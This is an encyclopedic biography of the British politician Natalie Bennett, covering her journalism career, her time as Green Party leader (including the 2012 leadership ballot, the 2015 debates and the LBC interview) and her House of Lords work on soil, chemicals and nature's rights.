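# Natalie Bennett: journalist, Green Party leader and member of the House of Lords

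## Who she is, and her career in journalism from 1988 to 2012

Natalie Bennett is an Australian-born British politician and former journalist. She worked in journalism from 1988 to 2012, led the Green Party of England and Wales from September 2012 to September 2016, and has sat in the House of Lords as Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle since October 2019.

The party she led began in Coventry in 1972 under the name PEOPLE and took its present form in 1990. The Scottish Greens are a separate party. For most of that time its members were wary of having a leader, and they had "principal speakers" instead until 2008, when they elected Caroline Lucas as their first leader. Lucas became their first MP in 2010 and was the only one for fourteen years. Each constituency for the House of Commons, the elected chamber, goes to the candidate with the most votes. Ferraro (2013) pointed out in *Force of nature*,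 when Bennett was new to the leadership, that this disadvantages a party whose support is spread thinly. The Greens won four seats at the 2024 general election and a fifth at a by-election in February 2026. Zack Polanski, leader since September 2025, then stood in Holborn and St Pancras, a London seat that Bennett had fought twice. His deputy, Rachel Millward, predicted that he would be the sixth Green MP, Jarvis (2026) reported in *Zack Polanski will be sixth Green MP after Holborn and St Pancras*. He came second with 32.8% of the vote, according to Self (2026) in *Green struggles expose the limits of ‘eco-populism’*.

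The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. Its members revise bills and question ministers. Most are life peers, who hold their seats for life but cannot pass their titles on to their heirs. Bennett was appointed to the Lords. She has stood for the Commons three times and lost each time.

### Three newspapers in New South Wales

Bennett was born in Sydney in 1966 and was the first of her family to go to university. She told Spanner in *Mightier than the Pen?*, a November 2014 interview, that she chose agricultural science at the University of Sydney because she had a romantic idea of becoming a farm manager. The course was mostly chemistry and biology, with a final year of animal husbandry, and she graduated in 1987. She gave up on managing a farm after working on a cattle property in North Queensland. According to the BBC's *Natalie Bennett* (2015), she had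 planned to spend a year there as a jillaroo (a female station hand) but lasted two months because she was not good enough on a horse. By then she had also decided that she was a generalist, and journalism seemed the obvious job for a generalist.

In 1988 she joined the Eastern Riverina Observer in Henty, a town of 863 people. "Basically, I was the newspaper," she told Spanner. She covered four towns and a large rural hinterland, from cake-baking prizes to referendums, and could write more or less what she liked. She spent eight months of 1990 backpacking around Europe and then went to the Cootamundra Herald. (The BBC profile has the backpacking before her first newspaper job, but Spanner's biography puts dates to each step and is probably the one to trust.)

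Bennett says she became an environmentalist in 1991, at Cootamundra, when an editor assigned her a story about a biodynamic farm. Biodynamic farming goes back to lectures by the Austrian occultist Rudolf Steiner and mixes ordinary organic methods with some mystical ones, but it was the soil that impressed Bennett. Although it was the middle of summer, the farmer leaned on his spade and easily turned over earth full of humus and earthworms. She told Spanner that on a typical Australian wheat farm at that time of year, the ground is like concrete and you would need a very large pickaxe.

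She was recalling this twenty-three years later, and it did not lead her straight into politics, as she joined the Green Party only in 2006. Still, the story fits what she has said elsewhere. When she told Ferraro which worries had made her join, she listed soil first, ahead of biodiversity and climate change. She later pressed the case for soil in the Lords, according to Groundswell's *Baroness Natalie Bennett*.

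In 1992 she moved to the Northern Daily Leader in Tamworth, which had 25 reporters, and became a union representative. The paper had two big strikes while she was there, which she says is very unusual for the regional press. Management wanted to rewrite the staff's terms and conditions and listed ten things to cut, including holiday pay, sick pay and the rules about breaks between shifts. A senior executive came from Sydney and told the staff, many of them young and frightened for their jobs, that they could reach an agreement by accepting some of the ten. Bennett's answer, as she gave it to Spanner, was that if someone suggests ten ways of jumping off a cliff, you are entitled to refuse them all.

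This account is Bennett's own and favours her, but Tony Gillies, who edited the paper and was on the other side of the conflict, remembers it too. He told Ferraro that he knew exactly where she stood in industrial disputes, and that in the end they had a "philosophical divide" over what was fair. Ann Newling, then a young reporter at the paper and later its editor, described Bennett to the BBC as intense, opinionated and interested in serious stories.

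During these years Bennett also studied for a second degree, in Asian studies, by distance learning at the University of New England, and got a first in 1994. She has called this her real education, because school had taught her to cram for exams and forget everything the next day. She studied subjects from Byzantine to Indian history and wrote every essay about women. According to Speakers for Schools' *Baroness Natalie Bennett*, she focused particularly on the female prime ministers of South Asia.

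### Bangkok

Bennett did not want to move to one of the big papers in Sydney or Melbourne, the usual next step for an ambitious regional reporter. She felt that Australia was too small, and she went to Thailand on an Australian volunteer programme to work in the Office of the National Commission on Women's Affairs.

The best date for her move to the volunteer post is 1995, which both Spanner and Ferraro give. UK Parliament's *Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle* dates the post from 1996 to 1997, while the BBC profile describes her as restless and applying "by 1993", which is probably just when she started looking. It is less clear when the post ended. Speakers for Schools gives its length as two years, which would take her to 1997, but Spanner's biography places her at the Bangkok Post from 1996. Either the two jobs overlapped or one of the dates is wrong by a year.

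At the commission she worked on Thailand's report to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination Against Women, which monitors how states carry out the UN treaty on women's rights. She had expected culture shock from Thailand, but found the move from newspapers to a bureaucracy a bigger shock. She also consulted for UN agencies, working on child labour for the International Labour Organization and women's health for the World Health Organization. The women's health work extended to India, Sri Lanka and the Maldives, according to *Natalie Bennett*, an interview in the Cambridge student newspaper Varsity.

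Bennett returned to journalism at the Bangkok Post, and by 1999 she was its chief international news sub-editor. A sub-editor, or copy editor in American usage, checks a reporter's text, cuts it to length, corrects the language and writes the headline. A chief sub-editor assigns the stories and is responsible for the result. Bennett had worked as a reporter in New South Wales, but from Bangkok onwards she mostly edited other people's stories. Sub-editors do not usually sign their work, so much less of it appears under her name than the length of this part of her career would suggest.

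Bennett began a master's degree in mass communication at the University of Leicester because the UN paid consultants more if they had a relevant higher degree. The subject was well timed, because the internet arrived while she was in Bangkok. She had been paying about ten pounds for a week-old British newspaper, and now she could read the Sydney Morning Herald online before it was on sale in Sydney. She told Spanner that her thesis was about how the internet could change people's relationship with the world and with the media. Speakers for Schools gives a narrower topic, the relationship between readers and texts on the internet, which seems more suited to a master's thesis. She completed the degree in 2001.

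In a February 2020 Lords debate on the future of the press, Bennett said that she had hand-coded her first website in 1999 and so had always been on both the old and new media sides (Parallel Parliament, *Cairncross Review Debate*, 2020).

### London

Bennett moved to London in 1999 and started as a freelance subeditor on national newspapers, including the Telegraph. She worked at The Times from 2000 to 2004 and then became a senior subeditor at The Independent.

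Bennett was for a period the page-one sub-editor at The Times, which Rupert Murdoch owned. She drew on the experience more than twenty years later, in a Lords debate of July 2025 about foreign powers and newspaper ownership, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Mergers Involving Newspaper Enterprises and Foreign Powers) Regulations 2025* (2025). She had watched closely for signs of Murdoch's influence and knew of only one case in which he had openly intervened in the coverage. But "evening after evening" she saw senior editors agonising over whether he would like this or that. The regulations under debate allowed a minister to step in on seeing improper influence, and her point was that influence of this kind would not be visible.

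Baroness Wheatcroft, who had been a senior editor at the same paper, disagreed. She told the House that she had differed vehemently with Murdoch over many things, and that his views were not at all a consideration in what she and her colleagues wrote. Both may be right about different people, since Bennett was describing what she overheard from the subs' desk and Wheatcroft was describing what went into her own decisions. Even on Bennett's account, it is not clear how often the agonising changed what went into the paper.

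In 2006 she began writing for Comment is Free, the Guardian's online opinion section, and became deputy editor of the Guardian Weekly. She took over as editor late in 2007 and stayed until March 2012. The Guardian Weekly is the Guardian's international edition and collects the week's reporting and comment for readers in Britain and abroad. It was founded in July 1919 in the hope of improving understanding between nations after the First World War, and in 2012 it had subscribers in more than 150 countries, according to InPublishing's *New Editor for Guardian Weekly*. When she left, she mentioned being able to shape the coverage of a whole newspaper, after shaping single stories and pages as a sub-editor.

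The change of job also ended her night shifts, which had left her little time to join anything. Soon afterwards, on 1 January 2006, she thought about the state of the climate, the soils and the oceans and joined the Green Party, more or less as a New Year's resolution.

### Blogs and feminism

Bennett has often called feminism her first politics. She traces it to the age of five, when her family would not let her have a bicycle because it was not ladylike. In London she expressed her feminism mainly through blogging.

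Bennett says in *From blog author Natalie Bennett* that she started her blog, Philobiblon, in July 2004, writing mostly about women's history. Spanner gives the year as 2006, but that is the date for the blog's present address, and a post from November 2005, *Book Review* (2005), is at an older one. In that post, Bennett, then a working newspaper journalist, reviewed a collection of the year's British blog writing and wondered whether the best of it was starting to rival the traditional press. Philobiblon later became a books blog with page references, because Bennett was writing it partly as notes for herself.

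Her more original contribution was the Carnival of Feminists. A blog carnival was a regular round-up of good posts on one theme, hosted by a different blogger each time. Carnivals already existed for historians and cat-lovers. Bennett told Gaden by email, in *The Carnival of Feminists*, that she had noticed male bloggers promoting themselves vigorously and very few women doing the same, so she started a carnival for feminists. The first edition appeared on her own blog on 19 October 2005, and later ones appeared on the first and third Wednesdays of each month.

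Philobiblon's *Calling All Feminist Bloggers* sets out the rules. Each blog could nominate only one post, which had to have substantial original content and some sense of women's place in the world. Bennett declined to define "feminist" and left each host to decide for her own edition. She would choose the hosts from as wide a range as she could. The purpose was to send readers to bloggers, particularly newer ones, and to put feminist bloggers in touch with one another.

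The Carnival of Feminists caught on fast. Nearly 50 bloggers wrote about how and when they had become feminists for the fourth edition, and Salon's *Carnival of feminists* (2005) covered it with delight. Philobiblon's *Carnival of Feminists*, the blog's archive for the project, lists No 67 just before the American election of 2008. Volunteers had kept very nearly to the schedule of two editions a month, which would have produced about 73 in three years. The archive goes up to at least No 71.

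Bennett, who founded the carnival, thought it had helped some women into mainstream media writing, but there is no count to support this. She told Gaden that she had hoped for a real dialogue between bloggers in rich and poor countries, but "that really hasn't worked out". By 2007 the carnival had covered four continents, and she was still looking for people in Africa and South America. Internet access was part of the problem, as was abuse, which in her observation fell hardest on women bloggers from ethnic minorities.

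She was also a trustee of the Fawcett Society, a charity that campaigns for equality between women and men. UK Parliament and Spanner both list the role as lasting from 2010 to 2014. Speakers for Schools gives 2012 as the end date, which is probably a mistake.

### Why she left journalism

Bennett took voluntary redundancy from the Guardian in 2012, and her deputy, Abby Deveney, succeeded her. In a parting statement printed in InPublishing, Bennett said that after a quarter of a century as a journalist she would like to "try to change the news, rather than report it".

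She has given versions of that reason ever since. A year later she told Ferraro that journalism influences decisions only indirectly, often in ways that are hard to see, and that she was tired of reporting the same mistakes. Her examples were the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the sending of British troops to Mali, though the last is hindsight, since the troops went in 2013, after she had left. In *Natalie Bennett interview* (Dathan, 2015), the repeating stories are African famines, political turmoil and violence. She told Spanner that you reach a point where you could take last year's story and change the place names.

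Bennett also left because she had been editor for more than four years and, as she admitted to Spanner, she does not tend to stick at things for very long. She had always expected to go from journalism to a charity or a think tank, and did not leave in order to lead a party. In the spring of 2012 she stood for the London Assembly, with little chance of winning, and planned to spend the following year growing vegetables, reading and writing a book about the economic and environmental mess and how to get out of it. (A book on rebuilding society, *Change Everything*, came out in 2024, according to Green European Journal's *Natalie Bennett*.) Then Lucas rang to say she would not stand again as leader. Bennett considered who was likely to get the job and thought she could do better. The party's members elected her in September 2012.

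## Leader of the Green Party, 2012 to 2016

The Green Party of England and Wales elects its leader every two years in a ballot of all members, who rank the candidates. If nobody wins a majority of first preferences, the candidates with the fewest votes drop out and their votes move to each voter's next choice. Members who dislike everyone on the ballot can vote to re-open nominations.

The leader has limited control over policy. Members vote on it at party conferences, and by 2015 anyone could read the results of forty years of votes, as James Dennison pointed out in a 2016 assessment of Bennett's leadership. (Dennison was a researcher at the European University Institute in Florence and was about to publish a book on the party.) A leader inherits these policies and has to defend them all, but can choose which to emphasise. Bennett told Spanner that the job was a team effort, in which other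 people worked out the best way to say things and she said them.

Bennett had no seat in Parliament. Lucas had given up the leadership to concentrate on holding her constituency, Brighton Pavilion, which left Bennett free to travel the country.

### From new member to leader

Bennett ran unsuccessfully for Camden Council, in London, within months of joining the party in 2006. She served on the party's national executive as internal communications co-ordinator from 2007 to 2011 and was the founding chair of Green Party Women. In 2010 she lost in Camden again and took 2.7% of the vote in Holborn and St Pancras at the general election. In 2012 she was fourth on the Green list for the London Assembly, where a party's list candidates take seats in order. She told Spanner that politics had taken over her life quite quickly. She loved canvassing, which meant talking to people from all walks of life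 for between thirty seconds and two minutes each.

Bennett had never won a public election when she entered the leadership contest that summer. The other candidates were Peter Cranie; Romayne Phoenix, who chaired the Coalition of Resistance; and Pippa Bartolotti, the leader of the Wales Green Party.

| Candidate | First round | Second round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natalie Bennett | 1,300 | 1,487 | 1,757 |
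| Peter Cranie | 902 | 976 | 1,204 |
| Romayne Phoenix | 429 | 585 | out |
| Pippa Bartolotti | 389 | out | |
| Re-open nominations | 28 | out | |

Bennett led from the start, with about 43% of first preferences. After Bartolotti and "re-open nominations" were eliminated, 187 of their 417 votes went to Bennett, 156 to Phoenix and 74 to Cranie. Bennett was then 38 votes short of a majority and 511 ahead of Cranie. Only Phoenix's 585 votes remained to be transferred, and 270 went to Bennett, 228 to Cranie and 87 to neither.

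Only 3,048 people voted, a turnout of 25.1%, which implies that the party had about 12,100 members. Roughly one member in seven had backed Bennett by the final round. The rules required the deputy to be of a different gender from the leader, so her victory disqualified two women from the deputy leadership election, which Will Duckworth, a councillor from Dudley, won. In 2014 Bennett was the only candidate for leader and beat "re-open nominations" by 2,618 votes to 183.

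She had set the party a target of ten MPs, and wanted some in every region.

### To the left of Labour

Two months into the job, Bennett told Littler and Rustin (2013), in the interview *Green Shoots*, that Labour had moved so far to the right that it had left a huge space for a progressive left-wing party. She wanted to fill it with policies the Greens already had, such as renationalising the railways, making the minimum wage a living wage and building more council housing. The party had difficulty getting these policies reported, and she said that when journalists rang the Greens, it was usually about something to do with ice floes.

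The Green Party's 2015 manifesto, *For the common good*, put figures on most of this programme. It set a target of £10 an hour for the minimum wage by 2020 and proposed capping the highest wage in any organisation at ten times the lowest. It would also have ended tuition fees and, in the longer term, introduced a basic income for everyone. BBC News' *Election 2015* reported that in February 2015 Bennett was campaigning for a wealth tax of 1% a year on people worth more than £3 million. The manifesto instead proposed taking 2% a year from the richest 1%, according to Prendiville's *The Green Party*, an academic study of the campaign.

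Bennett argued that the party's environmental programme depended on its economic one. She told Spanner in 2014 that people in Britain were using resources as if they had three planets, so the country had to cut back by two-thirds. But she said that a million people had relied on food banks in the previous year and others could not afford to heat their homes. Nobody could ask them to cut back that much, least of all in a democracy, so she concluded that some people would have to get more and others a lot less.

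Spanner suggested to Bennett that a global crisis needs everyone's help, and that placing the party so firmly on the left might be a mistake. She replied that no right-wing green position is philosophically coherent. A green conservative would probably dispute the first step of her argument and say that cleaner technology can cut resource use without cutting living standards nearly as much. Her reply also does not address whether right-leaning voters would support the party. She had been more practical about that in 2012, when she told Littler and Rustin that many Conservative voters already backed Green policies on local jobs, insulation and the banks, and that she needed to avoid words that would put them off.

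Some Greens were less sure after the 2015 election, including one quoted in the headline of Wigmore (2015), *This leftwing label is potentially unhelpful*. Environmentalists had a different complaint. The conservationist Mark Carwardine (2015) called the campaign shambolic and thought Bennett should have done for climate change what Nigel Farage, the leader of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), had done for immigration. Neil Carter, a political scientist at York, found in The Conversation's *Green Party opts for quantity with huge manifesto wishlist* that, by the manifesto's own costings, the money went to anti-austerity measures and not to the environment. He also thought its target of £30 billion from tax avoidance was hopelessly unrealistic.

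Opposition to spending cuts made the Greens distinctive in England, and Prendiville counts it among their main attractions. According to Dennison, over half of the people who voted Green in 2015 had voted Liberal Democrat in 2010, and fewer than 15% had voted Labour. Bennett did not move the party left by herself. Poletti and Dennison found in *The Green Surge and how it changed the membership of the party* that the many members who joined under her reinforced a shift that had already begun.

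### The surge in membership

Bennett had told Littler and Rustin that the party could go from two members of the European Parliament to six in 2014, but it got three. In its *Response to Ofcom Major Parties 2015 Consultation* (2015), the party pointed out that it had still done better than the Liberal Democrats, winning 8.0% of the vote in Great Britain and three seats, while they won 7.0% and one seat.

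The party's membership grew from 13,809 at the end of 2013 to more than 60,000 in April 2015, according to the Green Party (2015). Most of the growth came in a few months. Bright Green's *The Green surge* (2015) reports that membership rose from 18,000 at the start of September 2014 to about 43,500 on 18 January 2015, with much of the rise on three days in mid-January.

Estimates of how much the party's membership grew under Bennett depend on the starting point. Dennison says that it more than quadrupled, from 14,000 to around 65,000. The party's claim of "five-fold" growth fits a starting point of about 12,100 members in September 2012. Turnout figures for the 2016 leadership election imply that membership had slipped to about 53,000 by the time she left.

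Her part in this is harder to judge. Dennison credits her constant tours of local parties with laying the groundwork. But the timing points to the televised election debates. McQueen describes three waves of new members between October 2014 and January 2015, spurred by the broadcasters' plans to leave the Greens out.

### Who decided on the debates

In October 2014 the BBC, ITV, Channel 4 and Sky proposed three debates between different combinations of the leaders of the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and UKIP. None of the debates included Bennett. By early January, almost 300,000 people had signed a petition against leaving her out.

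On 8 January 2015 Ofcom, the communications regulator, published a draft list of "major parties" that added UKIP in England and Wales and left out the Greens. Broadcasters must offer a major party at least two election broadcasts and give it "due weight" in their coverage, while a smaller party that contests a sixth of the seats gets at least one broadcast. Several news outlets wrongly reported the draft list as a ruling on the debates, and Prendiville's study repeats the mistake. In its final decision, on 16 March, Ofcom (2015) kept the Greens off the list and stated that it had no role in choosing who took part in debates.

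The broadcasters had made that choice, and by then they had reversed it. In a joint statement of 23 January, they offered two debates among seven leaders, including Bennett (Sky, 2015). The Greens therefore got into the debates despite losing the argument over major-party status. Ofcom's list still had some bearing, because it left broadcasters legally free to exclude the Greens, as Full Fact's *Did Ofcom say the Greens can't take part in leaders' TV debates?* (2015) explained.

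The Green Party had argued to Ofcom that it had more members than UKIP, and that both UKIP MPs had won their seats as popular incumbents who defected. Ofcom considered membership a less robust measure because members are a small part of the electorate, according to BBC News' *Ofcom says UKIP, but not Greens, are 'major party'*.

The broadcasters said they had taken account of polls and of public support for a wider range of parties. They also had reason to reconsider because the prime minister, David Cameron, had refused to take part without the Greens. Prendiville quotes the BBC's Nick Robinson as saying that Cameron privately thought that if UKIP was going to hurt the Conservatives from the right, the Greens should hurt Labour from the left. Bennett gave Cameron credit for the stand but noted that he obviously had his own political interests. His refusal probably counted for more than the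 petition, because a leaders' debate without the prime minister would have been a weak programme.

### The LBC interview

On the morning of 24 February 2015, the day the party launched its campaign, Nick Ferrari interviewed Bennett on the radio station LBC. She said the Greens would build 500,000 homes for social rent and pay for them particularly by ending tax relief on private landlords' mortgage interest. Ferrari asked what the homes would cost.

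In the transcript in LBC's *Incredibly Awkward Interview With Natalie Bennett* (2015), Bennett first put the cost of the homes at £2.7 billion, which is £5,400 a home. Ferrari asked whether they were made of plywood. After a long pause she offered £60,000 a home, which would come to £30 billion. He said that £60,000 would buy a large conservatory and asked about the land. She coughed, mentioned having a huge cold, and then gave a figure of £6 billion a year, compared with a current budget of £1.5 billion, followed by "an overall saving of £4.5billion".

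Apart from the £2.7 billion, these numbers are consistent. Spending £6 billion a year for five years comes to £30 billion, or £60,000 a home. The £4.5 billion is the difference between the new yearly budget and the old one, so it was extra money she had to find, not a saving. She seems to have learned the right figures but lost track of what each one was for.

Later that day she corrected the total to £27 billion, or £54,000 a home. This is lower than £30 billion, perhaps because spending would have built up gradually. The manifesto has the housing budget rising to £6 billion "in the lifetime of the Parliament". It remains unclear whether the £54,000 includes land and how much councils would have borrowed. BBC News reported that the landlords' money would cover part of the £27 billion. According to PinkNews, Bennett said at a debate in March that the total would come from ending the relief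 and allowing councils to borrow. The manifesto lifts the caps on council borrowing as well as raising the budget, so the borrowing could be part of the £27 billion or on top of it.

The revenue estimate is the weakest part of the plan. In its manifesto, the party expected to raise £5.8 billion a year by ending tax relief on landlords' interest payments, enough to cover the whole bill over five years. *The Green interview*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, gives the example of a landlord who collects £70,000 in rent and pays £40,000 in interest and £10,000 in other costs. At a tax rate of 20%, the landlord owes £4,000 on the £20,000 profit. If the interest is no longer deductible, the tax rises to £12,000, or 60% of the profit. The IEA expected landlords to sell up, raise rents or find ways to avoid the tax, and thought the policy would most likely raise no new revenue.

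Even if landlords had stayed in the market, the sum may have been too high. Landlords claimed about £6 billion of relief on finance costs in 2012/13, according to Full Fact's *What landlords are getting from the government*. In the IEA's example, deducting £40,000 of interest saves only £8,000 in tax. If the £6 billion was the interest deducted rather than the tax saved, ending the relief would have raised about £1.2 billion a year at a 20% tax rate, or £2.4 billion at 40%.

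*What Natalie Bennett should have said*, from the renters' campaign group Generation Rent, was kinder. It called her vision deliverable, but it too found landlords' tax reliefs complicated to unpick, and it preferred a new tax on rents. The IEA piece had predicted that other parties might take up the idea, and the Chancellor did announce changes to landlords' reliefs that summer.

Bennett apologised to party members the same day. At the campaign launch a reporter asked whether she had let the party down, and Jenny Jones, the Green peer chairing the event, tried to block the question. The Independent reported that Bennett thanked Jones for the "kind attempt to protect me" and answered that the interview had been excruciating. The party announced no specific policies at the launch because a special party meeting had to approve them the following month. It had not yet published the costings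 of the programme Bennett went on air to promote, but she should still have remembered the main one.

### One seat

The Greens hoped to win four to six seats at the general election of 7 May 2015. They won 1,111,603 votes in England and Wales, or 4.1%. Including the separate Green parties in Scotland and Northern Ireland, the total was 1,157,630, or 3.8% of the UK vote, almost four times the share in 2010. Their only seat was Brighton Pavilion, which Lucas held with a majority of 7,967. The Scottish National Party, whose vote was concentrated in Scotland, won 56 seats with 4.7% of the UK vote.

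In Holborn and St Pancras Bennett took 7,013 votes, or 12.8%, up more than ten points on 2010 but nowhere near winning.

Journalists blamed Bennett's bad interviews for the party's fall in the polls, from double figures just after New Year to about 5% during the campaign. Prendiville thinks the controversy over her LBC interview passed in a couple of days. Dennison's analysis of survey data found that whether voters liked the leader made relatively little difference to the Green vote, but that the Greens were more vulnerable than any other party to seeming incompetent. An interview about a missing cost would hurt the party by making it seem incompetent, though his figures cannot show how many votes the LBC interview lost.

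### Departure, and Sheffield Central

Bennett announced on 15 May 2016 that she would not seek a third term. The Green Party (2016) credited her with phenomenal growth, its first million votes, its best result yet in London and a place in the debates. In 2015, 123 of its candidates won the 5% of the vote needed to get their £500 deposits back, up from four in 2010. Left Foot Forward's *Natalie Bennett to step down as Green Party leader* (2016) reported that the Greens had just lost four English councillors and had not made the gains they expected in Wales.

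Dennison agreed with much of the party's account and called Bennett's four years as leader probably the most successful in its history. In the comments, a member since 1974 objected that the Greens had won 15% in the 1989 European election. Dennison replied that the gains under Bennett were more stable and had come at a general election. He thought she was very good at enthusing people who already agreed with her, and that members almost universally praised her for it. When the party got into the debates and reporters began to treat it like any other, she could not defend its long list of policies. The party then fell back on protest and principle, and she took much of the blame for a weak campaign.

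Bennett explained her decision to step down by telling the Guardian that she was "not a smooth, spin-trained, lifelong politician", and that answering the question was both her strength and her weakness (quoted in Cordon, 2016, *Green party leader Natalie Bennett to quit at end of August*). This assesses her leadership more than it explains why she gave it up. She intended to stay fully engaged in the party. Lucas and Jonathan Bartley succeeded her as joint leaders in September 2016.

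Bennett stood for the Commons once more, in Sheffield Central at the general election of June 2017. The Greens had come second there in 2015 with 15.8%, although the Fabian Society noted that they were very far behind Labour. Bennett came third with 8.0%. The party also lost ground nationally, which Carter and Farstad attributed to the "Corbyn effect" in *The Greens in the UK general election of 8 June 2017*. Jeremy Corbyn, who had become Labour leader four months after the 2015 election, also opposed austerity, so the Greens were no longer alone in the space Bennett had described in 2012.

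## Her work in the House of Lords since 2019

Theresa May nominated Bennett for a peerage in her resignation honours, the list of appointments a departing prime minister may make. Bennett became a life peer on 7 October 2019, taking her title from Manor Castle, a ward in the Sheffield constituency she had fought in 2017. She gave her maiden speech on 17 October. According to Groundswell, it contains the first mention of tardigrades (microscopic animals that live in soil and moss) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

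Bennett was the second Green peer, after Jenny Jones, who joined the Lords in 2013. Until the 2024 election, the two outnumbered the party's MPs.

### What two peers can do

Two votes rarely decide anything in a chamber of several hundred members, so Bennett and Jones work mostly by raising subjects and getting ministers to answer. Lords procedure helps them. Any peer can question ministers and propose amendments to a bill, and, unlike in the Commons, nobody selects which amendments the House will debate. Lotteries, called ballots, decide who leads some debates and whose private member's bills come first. Individual members introduce these bills without the government, and few become law.

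Bennett and Jones say they won 14 ballots to lead debates in the session from July 2024 to April 2026. The subjects included airport expansion, beavers, baby milk and rape prosecutions. They also list 12 government bills that they made significant efforts to amend, whether or not they succeeded.

Bennett speaks on many subjects. From July 2024 to September 2025 she contributed 29,877 words on the Planning and Infrastructure Bill and 12,365 on the Mental Health Bill, and spoke on at least 27 other bills, according to Parallel Parliament. The archive Westminster Brief records her at 220 sittings between May 2025 and September 2026. On 22 July 2026 she spoke about compensation for infected blood, a development corporation for Cambridge and disability benefits, and the next day she took part in the last three debates before the summer recess. She cannot be an expert on all these subjects, but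 if she and Jones spoke on fewer, most debates would have no Green speaker.

Bennett and Jones divide subjects loosely. Each has to cover for the other, so their official spokesperson roles matter less. In Parallel Parliament's *Planning and Infrastructure Bill*, Bennett tells the House that she does not normally speak on transport and is standing in for Jones. In June 2026 Jones took the opening debate on the Social Housing Bill and Bennett took a day of the detailed scrutiny, an arrangement she called a tag team effort.

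Peers also deal with secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act. The Lords can normally accept or reject these rules but not amend them. A peer who objects can move a fatal motion, which would block the rules, or a regret motion, which records criticism without blocking them. The Greens used three fatal motions and four regret motions in the 2024–26 session. The Lords hardly ever passes a fatal motion, because most members think an unelected House should not overrule the government in this way. In February 2026 Bennett moved a fatal motion against regulations on protests that interfere with key national infrastructure, and lost by 295 votes to 62, according to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2026). About 60 peers from outside her party voted with her.

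### Committees, outside posts and research trainees

Bennett does not appear to have sat on a select committee, a small, formally appointed group of members that takes evidence and publishes reports. A seat on one would give her more influence than most of her other roles.

Bennett is active in all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), which are informal groups of MPs and peers with a shared interest and no official powers. She has a position in the APPG on antimicrobial resistance. In October 2025 she spent a week in Ukraine with the APPG on explosive weapons, looking at the effects of mines and unexploded ordnance. According to the UK Parliament's register of interests, five companies paid for the trip, including Safelane Global, which clears mines. The company has a clear interest in peers' support for mine clearance, and the register exists to make such connections public.

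Outside Parliament, she has been a vice-president of the Local Government Association, which represents councils, since 2020. Many peers hold this honorary post. She joined the editorial board of the Green European Journal in 2021 and, in 2023, the steering committee of the ABX Network, which tries to speed up the discovery of antibiotics. She was also on the board of the Green European Foundation from 2016 to 2020, according to UK Parliament.

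Peers get a daily allowance but no budget for staff, and outside organisations provide much of Bennett's research help. King's College London supplied a PhD student from 2021. The Aziz Foundation, which encourages British Muslims to take part in public life, has paid an intern. Since 2023 the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy has supported her research through a training scheme that pays stipends to two students. Antimicrobial resistance is one of the subjects she pursues most persistently. The society may have offered help because she was already interested, but its support surely makes it easier for her to keep working on it.

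### Soil, contaminated land and disinfectants

Bennett's best-known success, her proposal to add soil to the priority targets in the Environment Bill of 2021, lasted less than two months. The bill committed the government to setting such targets for air and water but not for soil. In The Ecologist's *Soil on troubled waters*, she wrote that Britain loses more than three million tonnes of topsoil a year. The government said it did not know enough about soil to set a target. Bennett replied that only about 0.4% of England's environmental monitoring budget goes on soil, which would explain the lack of knowledge. She also cited the Sustainable Soils Alliance, an expert group, which thought there was already enough data to set a target for soil structure.

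Peers from several parts of the House supported Bennett. Baroness Brown, who chaired the committee that advises the government on adapting to climate change, said in Parallel Parliament's *Environment Bill Debate* (2021) that three of the committee's eight urgent priorities concerned soil. One peer who had signed the amendment was more cautious, because many others could propose their own priorities. The Lords passed the amendment on 6 September 2021, according to the Soil Association's *Great news for soil! Our new report sets out what’s next*.

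The Commons can reject a Lords amendment and send the bill back, and the bill then passes between the two Houses until they agree. The Lords usually gives way. The Commons rejected the soil amendment, and the Act passed without it. Ministers promised a soil action plan and talked of setting targets later, but Bennett pointed out that promises recorded in Hansard are easier to evade than a law.

Bennett has also used amendments to campaign for Zane's Law, but it has not yet been included in an Act. It is named after Zane Gbangbola, a seven-year-old who died in 2014 when floodwater entered his home in Surrey. His parents believe he was killed by hydrogen cyanide that the water carried from an old landfill site nearby, but the coroner blamed carbon monoxide from a pump. The law would make councils keep public registers of contaminated land, and the case for such registers does not depend on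 which account is right.

Bennett's work on antimicrobial resistance, in which microbes evolve to survive the drugs meant to kill them, has led her to work on biocides, the chemicals in products such as disinfectants. She brought a private member's bill to control them in consumer products. It got a second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, but lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026.

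On 27 April 2026, just before the session ended, she moved a fatal motion against new rules on chemicals. Parallel Parliament's *Chemicals (Health and Safety) (Amendment, Consequential and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026) records the debate. Among other things, the rules extended the approval of up to 173 biocidal substances to July 2031. Bennett argued that Britain was falling behind the European Union, which had added 44 substances to its list of substances of very high concern since 2021, while Britain had added none. She also doubted that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace regulator that now handles chemicals, had enough staff.

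Baroness Sherlock, the minister, replied that without the rules, companies might no longer be able to sell the 173 substances, some of which disinfect drinking water. She said the regulator's technical staff for chemicals had grown from 262 to about 440 since 2021, and that the government would legislate by June 2027 to adopt six new EU hazard classes. Bennett said this would reassure the campaigners she had been working with, and withdrew the motion.

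Bennett probably did not want the motion to pass, given what would have happened to the disinfectants. It worked well as a way of getting a detailed answer, but it did not win much of a concession, since the government had already committed to the EU classes. Bennett at first thought the minister was promising a new Act, which both the regulator and a Lords committee considered necessary, but the minister meant more secondary legislation.

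### The Nature's Rights Bill

On 15 May 2026 Bennett came second in the ballot for private member's bills, high enough to give her bill time for debate. She introduced the Nature's Rights Bill on 1 June. Mumta Ito, a lawyer who founded the charity Nature's Rights, had written it, and Bennett had hosted its launch in the Lords, where speakers included the broadcaster Chris Packham, according to UWTSD, a Welsh university. The bill is 57 pages long, which is unusual for a private member's bill.

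Environmental law mostly restricts what people may do to nature. The Bill would give nature rights of its own, which people could enforce on its behalf. Evans (2026) points out in *Legal rights for nature* that a legal person does not have to be human, and that companies already have this status. The Bill's definition of nature includes living organisms, soils, the atmosphere and geological processes. Evans gives the example of the River Wye, which could become a "Nature Designated Entity" with guardians to represent it.

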